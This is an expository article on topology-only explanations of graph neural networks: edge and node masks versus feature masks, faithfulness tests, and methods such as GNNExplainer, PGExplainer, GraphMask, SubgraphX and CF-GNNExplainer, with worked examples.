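# Masking Edges and Nodes but Not Features When Explaining Graph Neural Networks

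## Graph neural networks, masks and tests of explanations

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its node features. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, treating atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Biologists use them on networks of interacting genes or proteins. A trained GNN outputs a prediction without an explanation, so researchers have developed explainers, which are methods that score parts of the input by their importance to a prediction.

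Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached to one of them. Suppose a GNN trained to recognize mutagenic molecules, those that cause mutations, flags nitrobenzene. An explainer might highlight the nitro group's bonds or its atoms, or it might pick out a single feature of one atom, such as the fact that it is nitrogen. A topology-only explanation selects edges or nodes and gives features no separate score, topology being the pattern of nodes and edges. Such an explanation is easy to draw on a molecule, but highlighting the nitrogen doesn't show whether the GNN relied on the atom's element or on its position in the graph, as a fork with two dead ends.

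### How a GNN combines features and edges

In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) write a graph as G = (V, E, X). V contains the graph's n nodes and E contains its edges. The features are in X, an n × d matrix with one row per node. Without its hydrogens, nitrobenzene is a graph with nine atoms as nodes and nine bonds as edges. With one column each for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, X is a 9 × 3 matrix with a single 1 in each row. Some graphs also have edge features, such as bond type.

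The network processes this input in layers. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give a general formula for one layer. With a sum as the way of pooling messages, it reads:

hᵥ′ = φ( hᵥ , Σ cᵤᵥ ψ(hᵤ, hᵥ) )

The sum runs over every node u that has an edge to v. The vector hᵥ is the current vector for node v, and before the first layer it is v's row of X. The function ψ turns a neighbour's vector into a message, and the coefficient cᵤᵥ scales that message. The sum pools the scaled messages, and the function φ combines the result with v's own vector to produce the new one, hᵥ′. Training sets the weights inside ψ and φ.

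A neighbour's features enter the formula only through the sum over edges. In nitrobenzene, the ring carbon next to the nitrogen receives the nitrogen's vector in the first layer. The oxygens are two steps away, so their features arrive in the second layer, as part of the nitrogen's vector. Without the carbon–nitrogen bond, these features cannot reach the ring, however many layers the GNN has. A high score for an edge can therefore reflect the existence of the connection, the features passed along it, or both. A node's own features enter φ directly, so the GNN still receives all of X even when every edge is removed.

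The common architectures differ in how they set cᵤᵥ:

- A graph isomorphism network (GIN) sets it to 1 for every edge, so messages add up unscaled.
- A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. For the carbon–nitrogen bond that is 1/√(4·4) = 0.25, and for a nitrogen–oxygen bond 1/√(4·2) ≈ 0.35.
- A graph attention network (GAT) computes it from the two nodes' vectors, then rescales so that the weights arriving at each node sum to 1.

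In a GCN or a GAT, the weight on one edge depends on which other edges exist, so "removing an edge" can mean deleting it and recomputing the remaining weights, or deleting it and leaving them unchanged.

In node classification, the model predicts each node's label from that node's vector after the last layer. With L layers, only nodes within L steps can influence the prediction. Longa and colleagues use the Infection benchmark, a directed graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of which have a feature marking them as infected. A node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node, so the right explanation for a node one or two steps away includes both topology (the path from an infected node) and a feature (the mark on that infected node).

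In graph classification, as in the mutagenicity example, the model predicts one label for the whole graph. A readout step first pools all the final node vectors into one by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Since the readout includes every node, even those without edges, a graph classifier can in principle ignore the bonds and count atom types.

### Masks

Most explainers express their answer as a mask, a set of weights that keep or suppress parts of the input. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, write the masked graph as two products:

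A′ = M_E ⊙ A  and  X′ = M_F ⊙ X

The adjacency matrix A is an n × n table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. M_E is the edge mask, M_F is the feature mask, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. An explainer that masks only edges replaces A with A ⊙ M_E and leaves the feature matrix X unchanged.

| Mask | Number of weights | For nitrobenzene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge mask | one per edge | 9 |
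| Node mask | one per node (n) | 9 |
| Feature mask, separate for each node | n × d | 27 |
| Feature mask, shared by all nodes | d | 3 |

Software often stores an undirected edge as two arrows, one in each direction, and may score each arrow separately, which would double the first entry to 18. The larger feature mask can pick out "nitrogen" on a particular atom, while the shared one can only show that the nitrogen column mattered somewhere in the molecule. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger mask and evaluates feature scores and edge scores independently.

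A node mask applies one weight to an atom's entire row of X, so it cannot separate one feature from another, even when it suppresses the atom by multiplying that row by zero. If each atom also had columns for charge and ring membership, a node mask would keep or suppress all of them together. Longa and colleagues convert edge masks into node masks by giving each node the average weight of its edges, so that they can compare the two. Neither kind can be converted into a feature mask in a similar way, because neither contains any information about the columns of X.

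In the House-Color benchmark, each graph contains one to three five-node "houses". Exactly one house has a single designed colour, which is green in the positive class and blue in the negative. A perfect edge mask highlights that house but omits its colour, so the mask has the same shape in both classes. A person can identify the colour only by looking at a coloured drawing of the graph.

Masks can be soft, with weights anywhere from 0 to 1, or hard, with only 0 and 1. Applying a threshold to a soft mask makes it hard. Amara and colleagues prefer to keep the k highest-scoring edges, because people can take in only so many elements and this caps the explanation's size however large the graph is. But the cut can be arbitrary when the graph has symmetries. For example, swapping nitrobenzene's two oxygens changes neither the connections nor the features. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in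 Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that masks related by such a symmetry give exactly the same graph-level output. If k leaves room for only one of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, no test based on the model's output can rank one above the other.

All this applies to explainers that vary the input of a trained model while its weights stay fixed. A self-explainable GNN instead builds the selection into the model. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, write such a model as g(G) = f(q(G)), where q extracts a subgraph and f predicts from it. In practice, q usually scores edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The subgraph's nodes can keep their features, so f may still base its prediction on atom types even though the explanation consists of edges. Information from outside the subgraph can also reach f. Azzolin, Longa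 and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, attribute some of this leakage to soft scores, which reduce the influence of unselected parts but not to zero.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Two tests check an explanation against the model, and both rerun the model on an altered graph. Sufficiency is how well the prediction survives when we keep only the explanation. Necessity is how much the prediction changes when we remove the explanation and keep the rest. Write S for the explanation, G∖S for everything else, and p for the probability the model gives to the class in question. Longa and colleagues use the differences

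sufficiency: p(G) − p(S), where smaller is better

necessity: p(G) − p(G∖S), where larger is better

and average each over 99 thresholds, because their masks are soft. Suppose the GNN gives nitrobenzene a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic, the nitro group alone gets 0.90, and the molecule without it gets 0.35. The differences are 0.05 and 0.60, so the nitro group is nearly sufficient and fairly necessary.

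Amara and colleagues also count changed labels over N predictions:

fid₋ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(Sᵢ) = ŷ(Gᵢ)]

fid₊ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(Gᵢ∖Sᵢ) = ŷ(Gᵢ)]

where ŷ is the predicted label and 1[·] equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A fid₋ of 0 means every explanation was sufficient to reproduce its label, and a fid₊ of 1 means every removal changed it. The plus and minus signs are unfortunately not standard. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) has them the other way round, with Fidelity⁺ for sufficiency, so scores from different papers are comparable only after a look at the formulas.

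Neither test is enough alone. The whole graph is always sufficient but explains nothing. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues consider a classifier that returns "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge. Any single edge is a sufficient explanation for a "yes", but if the graph has other edges, that edge has zero necessity because removing it changes nothing. They therefore rescale both scores so that higher is better and take the harmonic mean, which falls to zero when either score does.

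The result is only an estimate of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, because it depends on how one alters the graph. Some metrics set the features outside the explanation to zero. Others also delete the edges outside it, or a random subset of them. Azzolin and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering Faithfulness* that the same explanation can get very different scores under different choices. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, has separate faithfulness measures for explanations that include feature scores and for purely structural ones. The distinction matters for topology-only explanations because an edge mask doesn't specify which features to suppress. A test will therefore often leave the remaining atoms with all their features, and whatever those features contribute counts towards the subgraph's score.

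### Faithful and plausible explanations

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect, or an annotated answer. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, measure this match by dividing the number of elements in both the explanation and the annotation by the number in either. For MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules with mutagenicity labels, they accept carbon rings with an NH₂ or an NO₂ group as valid answers. When a graph has several valid answers, they score the explanation against the closest one.

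Such a score measures agreement with the annotator, and it measures agreement with the model only if the model learned the annotated rule. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes work by Faber and colleagues, who describe how a model could learn a different rule. In their example, graphs of class 0 contain motif A and graphs of class 1 contain motif B, where a motif is a small connection pattern such as a ring. A GNN can classify all of them correctly by predicting 1 when it detects B and 0 otherwise. An explainer that highlights A in a class 0 graph matches the annotation perfectly, so its explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful because the GNN did not use A.

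The annotation is also not always the smallest pattern that is enough to predict the label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) examined a popular benchmark whose annotated explanation is a five-node house, and found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle inside the house predicts the label about as well. An explainer that returned the triangle would score lower on plausibility even if the GNN had used only the triangle.

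Which property an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Amara and colleagues distinguish users who want to explain a phenomenon (the true labels) from users who want to explain the model. Nerini and colleagues hold that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour even where it departs from human labels. That seems right for judging an explainer, because a chemist who learns a true fact about nitro groups from an unfaithful explanation has still learned nothing about the GNN. Faithfulness is harder to establish, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes, because the correct explanation is rarely known outside synthetic data.

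Sometimes a faithful explanation involves no edges. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a GNN out of decision trees, so that its rules can be read directly, and trained it to tell enzymes from other proteins in the PROTEINS dataset. The model counts the nodes that represent certain chemical structures and predicts "enzyme" if there are not too many. It makes no use of how the nodes connect. If the two tests of an edge mask delete edges but keep every node, the prediction of a model like this never changes, so any set of edges counts as perfectly sufficient and completely unnecessary. Deleting the nodes as well may change the prediction, because it also removes their features.

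## How explainers mask edges and nodes

Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, so an explainer that either keeps or drops each bond chooses among 2⁹ = 512 possible explanations, few enough for a computer to try them all. A molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion possible explanations. The main explainers differ mostly in how they avoid trying every subset of bonds and in how they change the graph to test one.

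### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed an edge mask whose objective several later methods adopted. The input is a trained GNN, a graph and one prediction. To explain a node's label, the method first cuts the graph down to the nodes and edges within L steps of that node, where L is the GNN's number of layers. It then looks for a small subgraph S that has as much mutual information as possible with the prediction Y:

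MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. H(Y) doesn't depend on S, so the best subgraph is the one on which the GNN's prediction is most certain. But that prediction might be a different class from the original one, so the version that Ying and colleagues optimize in practice uses the probability of the originally predicted class, ŷ.

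There are still too many subgraphs to try. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a real number, collected in a matrix M, and a sigmoid function σ turns each number into a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts M in small steps to minimize

−log P( Y = ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X )

Only the adjacency matrix A carries a mask. (GNNExplainer can learn a feature mask at the same time, but the edge mask works without one.)

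The justification for soft weights is somewhat weak. Ying and colleagues treat each edge as being kept or dropped independently, with its weight as the probability of keeping it. They then replace the average result over all random subgraphs with the result on one average subgraph. Jensen's inequality would support this swap if the objective were convex, which it isn't for a neural network. They acknowledge this and report that the optimization often finds good explanations anyway.

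Two penalties shape the mask. The size penalty is the sum of all the weights, and it keeps the mask small. The entropy penalty for an edge with weight ω is −ω log ω − (1−ω) log(1−ω), which is highest at ω = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Afterwards, a threshold removes the low weights. Ying and colleagues capped the explanation's size at that of the planted motif on synthetic graphs and at 10 on real ones.

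The objective does not require the remaining edges to be connected. When the task is to label a node, they usually are, because an edge that cannot pass a message towards that node has no effect on the prediction. A graph classifier pools all the nodes in the graph, so separate fragments can each affect the prediction. For functional groups in chemistry, Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece.

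### A node with three neighbours

Consider a GNN with one layer that adds a node's own value to the values of its neighbours. The node has value 1, and its neighbours have values 3, 0.5 and −1. The sum is 3.5. This is the logit, the number that a sigmoid turns into a probability, here 0.97 for the positive class. With edge weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ the logit becomes

z = 1 + 3ω₁ + 0.5ω₂ − ω₃

Suppose the size penalty is 0.05 per unit of mask, and leave out the entropy penalty for now.

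| Mask | Logit z | −log σ(z) | Size penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 3.65 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.081 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.068 |

Going from the full graph to the mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) cuts the loss from about 0.180 to 0.081, and nearly all of that drop comes from the penalty. The logit also rises, from 3.5 to 3.65, because the mask almost removes the neighbour with value −1. The loss falls when the predicted class becomes more probable, even if the masked graph doesn't reproduce the original one. So a neighbour that counts against the prediction gets a weight near zero, just like a neighbour that makes no difference.

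Whether the best mask keeps the second neighbour depends on the size penalty. At 0.05, the best mask is (1, 0, 0), which drops it. At 0.005, the default in DGL, a software library for GNNs, (1, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.021 and (1, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.023, so the second neighbour stays. The entropy penalty is zero for both masks, so it doesn't affect this comparison.

In all these cases the first edge gets most or all of the credit, but the mask doesn't show whether this is because of the connection or the neighbour's value of 3. The two enter the logit as a product, 3ω₁, so multiplying either the edge or the value by 0.9 gives 2.7. In this example the value is responsible, because all three neighbours connect to the node in the same way and only their values differ. But someone who saw only a drawing with one thick edge and two thin ones could easily conclude that the first neighbour's position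 was special.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network to score edges in many graphs. Their method, PGExplainer, first runs the trained GNN and takes each node's vector after the last layer, zᵢ. For a graph classifier, the score of the edge between nodes i and j is

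ωᵢⱼ = MLP( [zᵢ ; zⱼ] )

where the semicolon joins the two vectors end to end and MLP is an ordinary neural network. For node classification the input also includes the vector of the node under explanation, since the same edge may matter for one node's label and not for another's.

The scores then have to become a mask. During training PGExplainer draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and sets the edge's weight to

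σ( (log ε − log(1−ε) + ωᵢⱼ) / τ )

A high score makes a weight near 1 more likely, and a low temperature τ pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. The weight still changes smoothly with the score, so gradient descent can train the small network. Each training step runs the GNN on the masked graphs, compares the new predictions with the GNN's full original probabilities, and updates the small network. Ignoring the penalties, the ideal mask in the three-neighbour example would therefore return the logit to exactly 3.5.

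PGExplainer outputs one score per edge and no feature scores, but features still affect the edge scores because the vectors zᵢ encode them. On molecules, the small network could learn to give a high score to any bond between a nitrogen and an oxygen. The output would still be a list of bonds, even though the rule depends on atom types.

After training, explaining a new graph takes only one pass through the small network, and Luo and colleagues report speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. They also report better explanations, with relative AUC gains of up to 13.0% on node classification and 24.7% on graph classification. AUC here is the chance that a random edge inside the annotated motif ranks above a random edge outside it, so these gains are in plausibility.

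The choice of annotation matters a lot for molecules. Luo and colleagues treat the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanation for mutagenic molecules, and fault GNNExplainer for highlighting a carbon ring, since rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. Ying and colleagues had listed the carbon ring among GNNExplainer's correct findings.

### GraphMask and hindsight bias

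An explainer that optimizes a fresh mask for each prediction can find a subgraph that gives the right output but isn't what the model used. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, called this hindsight bias and built a test for it. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, and each edge has a colour. Given two colours x and y, a one-layer GNN must decide whether there are more x edges than y edges. The trained model is always right, which requires it to count every edge of both colours. A faithful explanation therefore contains all of those edges and no others.

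GNNExplainer selected only edges of the right colours but found 16.8% of them. If the answer is "more x than y", a single x edge is enough to reproduce it, and the size penalty removes the rest. If the answer is "no", an empty graph reproduces it. Such a mask passes a sufficiency test perfectly but doesn't show that the GNN counts.

GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose, found 100% of the relevant edges, and 98.8% of the edges it selected were relevant. It works on messages, separately in each layer. For the message m from node u to node v in layer k, a gate g decides between the original and a replacement:

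m̃ = g · m + (1 − g) · b

Here g is 1 or 0, and b is a learned baseline, one vector per layer that replaces every dropped message. Deleting messages outright could change the output of a GNN that depends on the number of neighbours, even where the content of a message is irrelevant. In the three-neighbour example, if the gates are (1, 0, 0) and b is −0.25, the logit is 1 + 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 3.5, the same as the original. In practice all graphs share the same b, so the match will rarely be exact.

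A small network computes each gate from the message and the vectors of u and v in the previous layer. Training minimizes the number of open gates, summed over all layers and training graphs, while keeping the prediction within a set tolerance of the original. As with PGExplainer, the network is the same for every graph, so it cannot overfit its gates to a single prediction. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues optimized each graph's gates separately, GraphMask found only 26.2% of the relevant edges.

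GraphMask also restricts the gates at each layer to information available to the GNN at that layer, with none from later layers. PGExplainer lacks this safeguard because it scores edges from the vectors after the last layer, when the GNN has nearly finished computing its prediction. The star test didn't include PGExplainer, so it is unclear how much this matters on that test.

The same problem appeared in a real model, a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people and places across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy changed by only 0.4%. GNNExplainer assigned the bottom layer 4.3% of its total score, yet removing that layer's edges lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. GraphMask clearly identified the important layers more faithfully here, but it still masks only edges and doesn't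 examine the node information in the messages it keeps.

### SubgraphX

A mask may keep edges that are scattered across the graph. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that people find disconnected pieces hard to understand, and their method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs.

It searches by pruning. The search starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with that node's edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps the largest piece, so pruning the nitrogen from nitrobenzene would also discard both oxygens. Each run continues until the subgraph is small enough. With many possible orders of removal, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats the process and learns from earlier runs. At each step it picks the removal a with the highest value of

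Q(a) + λ R(a) √N / (1 + C(a))

Q(a) is the average final score of earlier runs that chose this removal, and R(a) is the score of the subgraph it leaves. C(a) is the number of times earlier runs chose the removal, and N is the total count for all removals available at that step. The second term shrinks as C(a) grows, which steers the search towards removals it has rarely tried, and λ sets the strength of this effect. Yuan and colleagues used 20 runs per graph and returned the final subgraph with the best score.

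SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its players. The candidate is one player, and each node outside it is another. SubgraphX takes a random group of the outside nodes and measures how much the predicted probability rises when the candidate joins them. It averages the rise over 100 such groups, drawn only from nodes within L steps of the candidate to save time.

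To run the GNN without a node, SubgraphX sets that node's features to zero and leaves the node and its edges in the graph. Yuan and colleagues chose this because GNNs can be very sensitive to changes in structure. The explanation consists only of structure, even though every score behind it comes from altering features.

In the three-neighbour example, the first neighbour's exact Shapley value is 0.30, the second's is 0.06 and the third's is −0.12. Unlike a GNNExplainer mask, these scores distinguish neighbours that count against the prediction from irrelevant ones. They don't show whether the 0.30 comes from the first neighbour's value of 3 or from its edge, because setting the value to zero and cutting the edge have the same effect on the sum.

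On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Removing SubgraphX's explanations lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the other two. This test of necessity somewhat favours SubgraphX, because the Shapley value already includes the drop in probability when a candidate subgraph is removed from a nearly complete graph, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimize sufficiency. Yuan and colleagues also count it as a success that SubgraphX highlights carbon rings in mutagenic molecules, although Luo and colleagues had treated such rings as uninformative.

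### CF-GNNExplainer

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the fewest edge deletions that change a node's predicted label. Their method replaces A with P ⊙ A, where P contains only zeros and ones, and minimizes

L = L_pred + β L_dist

L_dist is the number of deleted edges. L_pred lowers the probability of the original label and becomes zero once the label changes. As in GNNExplainer, gradient descent adjusts soft values, which initially keep every edge. At each step, the method thresholds these values at 0.5 to get a binary P and runs the GNN on the resulting graph. If the label changes, it saves the set of deleted edges unless an earlier set was smaller. After up to 500 steps, it returns the smallest set it found, so the user doesn't have to choose a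 size in advance.

The features stay fixed. The method never deletes a node's link to itself, so each node always receives its own vector from the previous layer. Lucic and colleagues say that graphs don't always have features to change, and they leave changing them to future work.

This can make it impossible to find a counterfactual. In the three-neighbour example, deleting the first edge lowers the logit from 3.5 to 0.5, which is still positive. Deleting the first two lowers it to 0, which is the boundary between the classes and the lowest value that deletions can reach. Changing the first neighbour's value from 3 to −1, or adding an edge to a node with value −4, would bring the logit to −0.5 and flip the label. Most counterfactual methods still only delete edges, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), which presents a method that also adds them. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers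 for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes several other methods that both add and delete edges.

Lucic and colleagues tested their method on three synthetic benchmarks, where the GNN has to recognize nodes in a planted motif.

| Benchmark | Nodes whose label changed | Edges deleted, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 |

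For nodes in the motifs, at least 94% of the explanations were correct, meaning that they deleted only edges inside the motif. Deleting GNNExplainer's top five edges changed the label of just 19% of the nodes in BA-Shapes. As Lucic and colleagues point out, GNNExplainer wasn't built to find deletions that change the label, but the gap shows that a sufficient explanation can have little to do with a necessary one. None of the three benchmarks has informative node features, so leaving features fixed didn't hurt the method's performance. The results don't show how it would do where features matter.

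### What edge gradients explain

The edge gradient is a much simpler way to score an edge. It measures how fast the model's output changes as the edge's weight moves away from 1. Another simple method is occlusion, which deletes the edge and records the change in output. In the three-neighbour example, both methods give scores of 3, 0.5 and −1. Shapley values give the same scores when computed on the logit instead of the probability.

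*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) shows that GNNExplainer often does little more than take the sign of these gradients. It proves that for a GNN with one linear layer, the mutual information is highest when the mask keeps exactly the edges with a positive contribution, which in the example is the mask (1, 1, 0). For larger models, it proves that the best weight for an edge is 1 if the edge's gradient stays positive for every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if the gradient stays negative.

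The size penalty pushes every edge weight towards zero at the same constant rate, so an edge is kept only if raising its weight improves the prediction term at a higher rate. If all three weights in the example start at 0.5, raising the second one improves the prediction term at a rate of 0.048, just under the penalty of 0.05. Gradient descent therefore begins to remove this edge, even though it supports the prediction. The entropy penalty has zero gradient at 0.5, but once a weight moves away from 0.5, the penalty pushes it further in the same direction.

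To test whether real masks behave like this, He, Mishne and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with those from a rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. The similarity was 0.998 on a synthetic task where a one-layer linear GNN decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, and 0.85 for a four-layer GNN on the Infection benchmark.

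The theory fits graph classifiers less well. When He, Mishne and colleagues varied the edge weights in those models between 0 and 1, almost all the gradients changed sign, so the condition in their proof fails. They still found a resemblance, and suggest that the penalties may explain it. Their proofs also consider one edge at a time and mostly cover linear models with two classes. The researchers leave trained explainers such as PGExplainer to future work.

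A weight near 1 in a GNNExplainer mask is a poor measure of how much an edge contributes. With a small enough size penalty, the neighbours with values 3 and 0.5 both get weights near 1. Running the method again with the opposite class as the target can also recover evidence against a prediction. On the red and blue task, the first mask minus the second had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

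The gradients also mix the effect of a connection with the effect of features, so the confusion between the two isn't limited to any one explainer. He, Mishne and colleagues derive the gradient for an edge from i to j in a single layer as a product of three factors: the effect of j's new vector on the output, the effect of i's vector on j's, and i's vector itself. In the first layer, i's vector is its row of features. If those features double and the other two factors stay the same, the edge's score doubles too, although the graph's connections haven't changed.

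For a linear GNN, this gradient at each layer equals the change in output from deleting the edge in that layer alone, so occlusion has the same ambiguity.

### Settings in software

Whether "GNNExplainer" means an edge mask alone depends on the software and its settings. PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a library for building GNNs, has one setting for edges and another for nodes and their features. The line `edge_mask_type='object'` requests one weight per edge. The setting `node_mask_type` controls the rest:

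| `node_mask_type` | What GNNExplainer learns besides the edge mask |
| --- | --- |
| `'attributes'` | one weight for each feature of each node |
| `'common_attributes'` | one weight for each feature, shared by all nodes |
| `'object'` | one weight for each node |
| `None`, or left out | nothing |

The first two rows turn on a feature mask, and the last row gives a topology-only explanation. The GNNExplainer example in PyG's tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses `'attributes'`, so anyone who copies it also gets feature scores. For PGExplainer, the tutorial sets only the edge mask and warns that adding `node_mask_type` causes an error.

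DGL's version of GNNExplainer always learns a feature mask, with one weight per feature shared by all nodes, and multiplies the features by it while learning the edge mask. In the documentation's example on Cora, a network of scientific papers, the printed feature weights are all between 0.26 and 0.30. The edge scores in that example therefore come from a GNN running on features scaled to less than a third of their normal size. Discarding the feature mask afterwards would leave what looks like a topology-only explanation, but with different edge scores from those the edge objective alone might have produced.

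## Reasons given for leaving features intact

Papers that score only edges or nodes tend to justify the choice in a sentence or two. Some of the reasons are good, but they mostly support leaving features out of explanations for a particular task rather than out of explanations in general.

### Structure as the object of study

Longa and colleagues compared twelve explainers and excluded explanations of single features because these are "not representative of the underlying topological structure" they were interested in. They add that most earlier comparisons also excluded them.

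That is a fair way to limit a study of how GNNs learn shapes, but a GNN's predictions may depend on more than shapes, and there is some evidence of this in their own results. House-Color is the only one of their four graph-classification datasets with informative features, and the only one where a node explainer has higher plausibility than every edge explainer. They attribute this to the features. The evidence is mixed, because edge explainers as a group still did better than node explainers on House-Color.

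On House-Color, the GAT was the only architecture with no class that any explainer could explain well. Longa and colleagues say this is because attention relies strongly on node features, while "none of the studied explainers operate on node features". This isn't quite true of the gradient-based explainers in the study, which start from one derivative per feature and then condense these into one number per node, for example by taking the largest. So some information about features was available, but it was discarded to fit the format of the explanations.

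### Readability

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for explaining predictions with connected subgraphs. The first is that motifs are the building blocks of complex networks and may determine how those networks function, in fields from biochemistry to neurobiology. The second is that people understand connected subgraphs more easily. For this they cite an earlier literature survey by some of the same researchers, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), not an experiment with readers. Amara and colleagues also prefer connected explanations because they consider them easier to understand.

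Both arguments support keeping the selected edges together, but neither is a reason not to mark features. For example, a chemist could highlight nitrobenzene's nitro group and also mark "nitrogen" as the feature that mattered.

Readability is a better reason for leaving features intact when there are many of them. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and 1,433 features per paper, each recording whether the paper contains a particular word. An edge mask for the whole graph needs 5,429 weights, while a separate feature mask for every node needs about 3.9 million, which nobody could read. But a feature mask shared by all nodes needs only 1,433, and a list of the ten highest-scoring words is about as easy to read as a list of ten edges. Readability therefore favors short explanations, whether they list edges or words, and only user studies can show which kind helps people more.

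### Simplicity

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* that the important edges determine the nodes they connect. They say that many explainers therefore look only for edges, "for simplicity".

Choosing the edges of an explanation also determines its nodes, but not which features are important, because each node is included with its whole row of the feature matrix X. A node without edges can never be included this way, even if it affects a graph classifier's prediction.

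In a footnote, Li and colleagues also describe node features as less effective than graph structure for explanations. A case study by Amara and colleagues suggests the opposite. They explained the predictions of a GNN that detects fraud on eBay in a graph of 288,853 nodes. Of these, 207,749 are transactions with 114 features each. The rest, whose features are all zero, are things that transactions can share, such as payment tokens, email addresses and shipping addresses.

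Fraud can show up in a transaction's features, such as a sudden change in a user's behaviour that may mean someone has taken over the account, or in its connections, such as a link to a payment token already used for fraud. GNNExplainer was by far the most effective explainer here, and Amara and colleagues credit its separate scores for edges and features. For two of the other explainers, they derived the edge scores from the feature scores. The result is only suggestive, because GNNExplainer differs from the other methods in more than its feature mask.

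### A common format for benchmarks

A benchmark that ranks a dozen explainers needs their outputs in the same form. Longa and colleagues chose node masks because more of the explainers in their classification score nodes. Amara and colleagues, who focused on edges, converted node masks into edge masks by giving each edge the average score of its two nodes. They then kept the same number of edges from every method so that no explainer could benefit from returning a larger explanation.

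This is a good practical reason, but the conversions distort the masks. Suppose a path of four nodes has three edges with weights 1, 0 and 1. Averaging the edges at each node gives node weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Averaging those back gives edge weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, so the middle edge has gone from irrelevant to fairly important.

The distortion can matter in practice. In *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, Akkas and Azad (2025) used explainers' scores to decide which edges to delete from a graph. One explainer, GraphSVX, scores nodes, and they say that averaging those node scores to get edge scores limited its performance.

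Feature scores fit into benchmarks less easily than node scores because a common format of one number per edge or node cannot represent them. But a benchmark can score edges and features separately and report both.

### Uses that need only edges or nodes

Akkas and Azad probably have the best reason for ignoring feature scores. They delete edges to make a trained GNN run faster, so they need only edge scores. They average each edge's scores over all the node predictions that use it, then delete the edges with the lowest averages. On Cora, deleting 80% of the edges reduced accuracy by less than 2% and cut the computation for passing messages by 64%.

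These scores, however, don't fully explain the predictions. If a GNN is nearly as accurate with a fifth of its edges, the deleted edges may have carried the same information as the remaining ones, or the GNN may rely mostly on the nodes' own features. The edge scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

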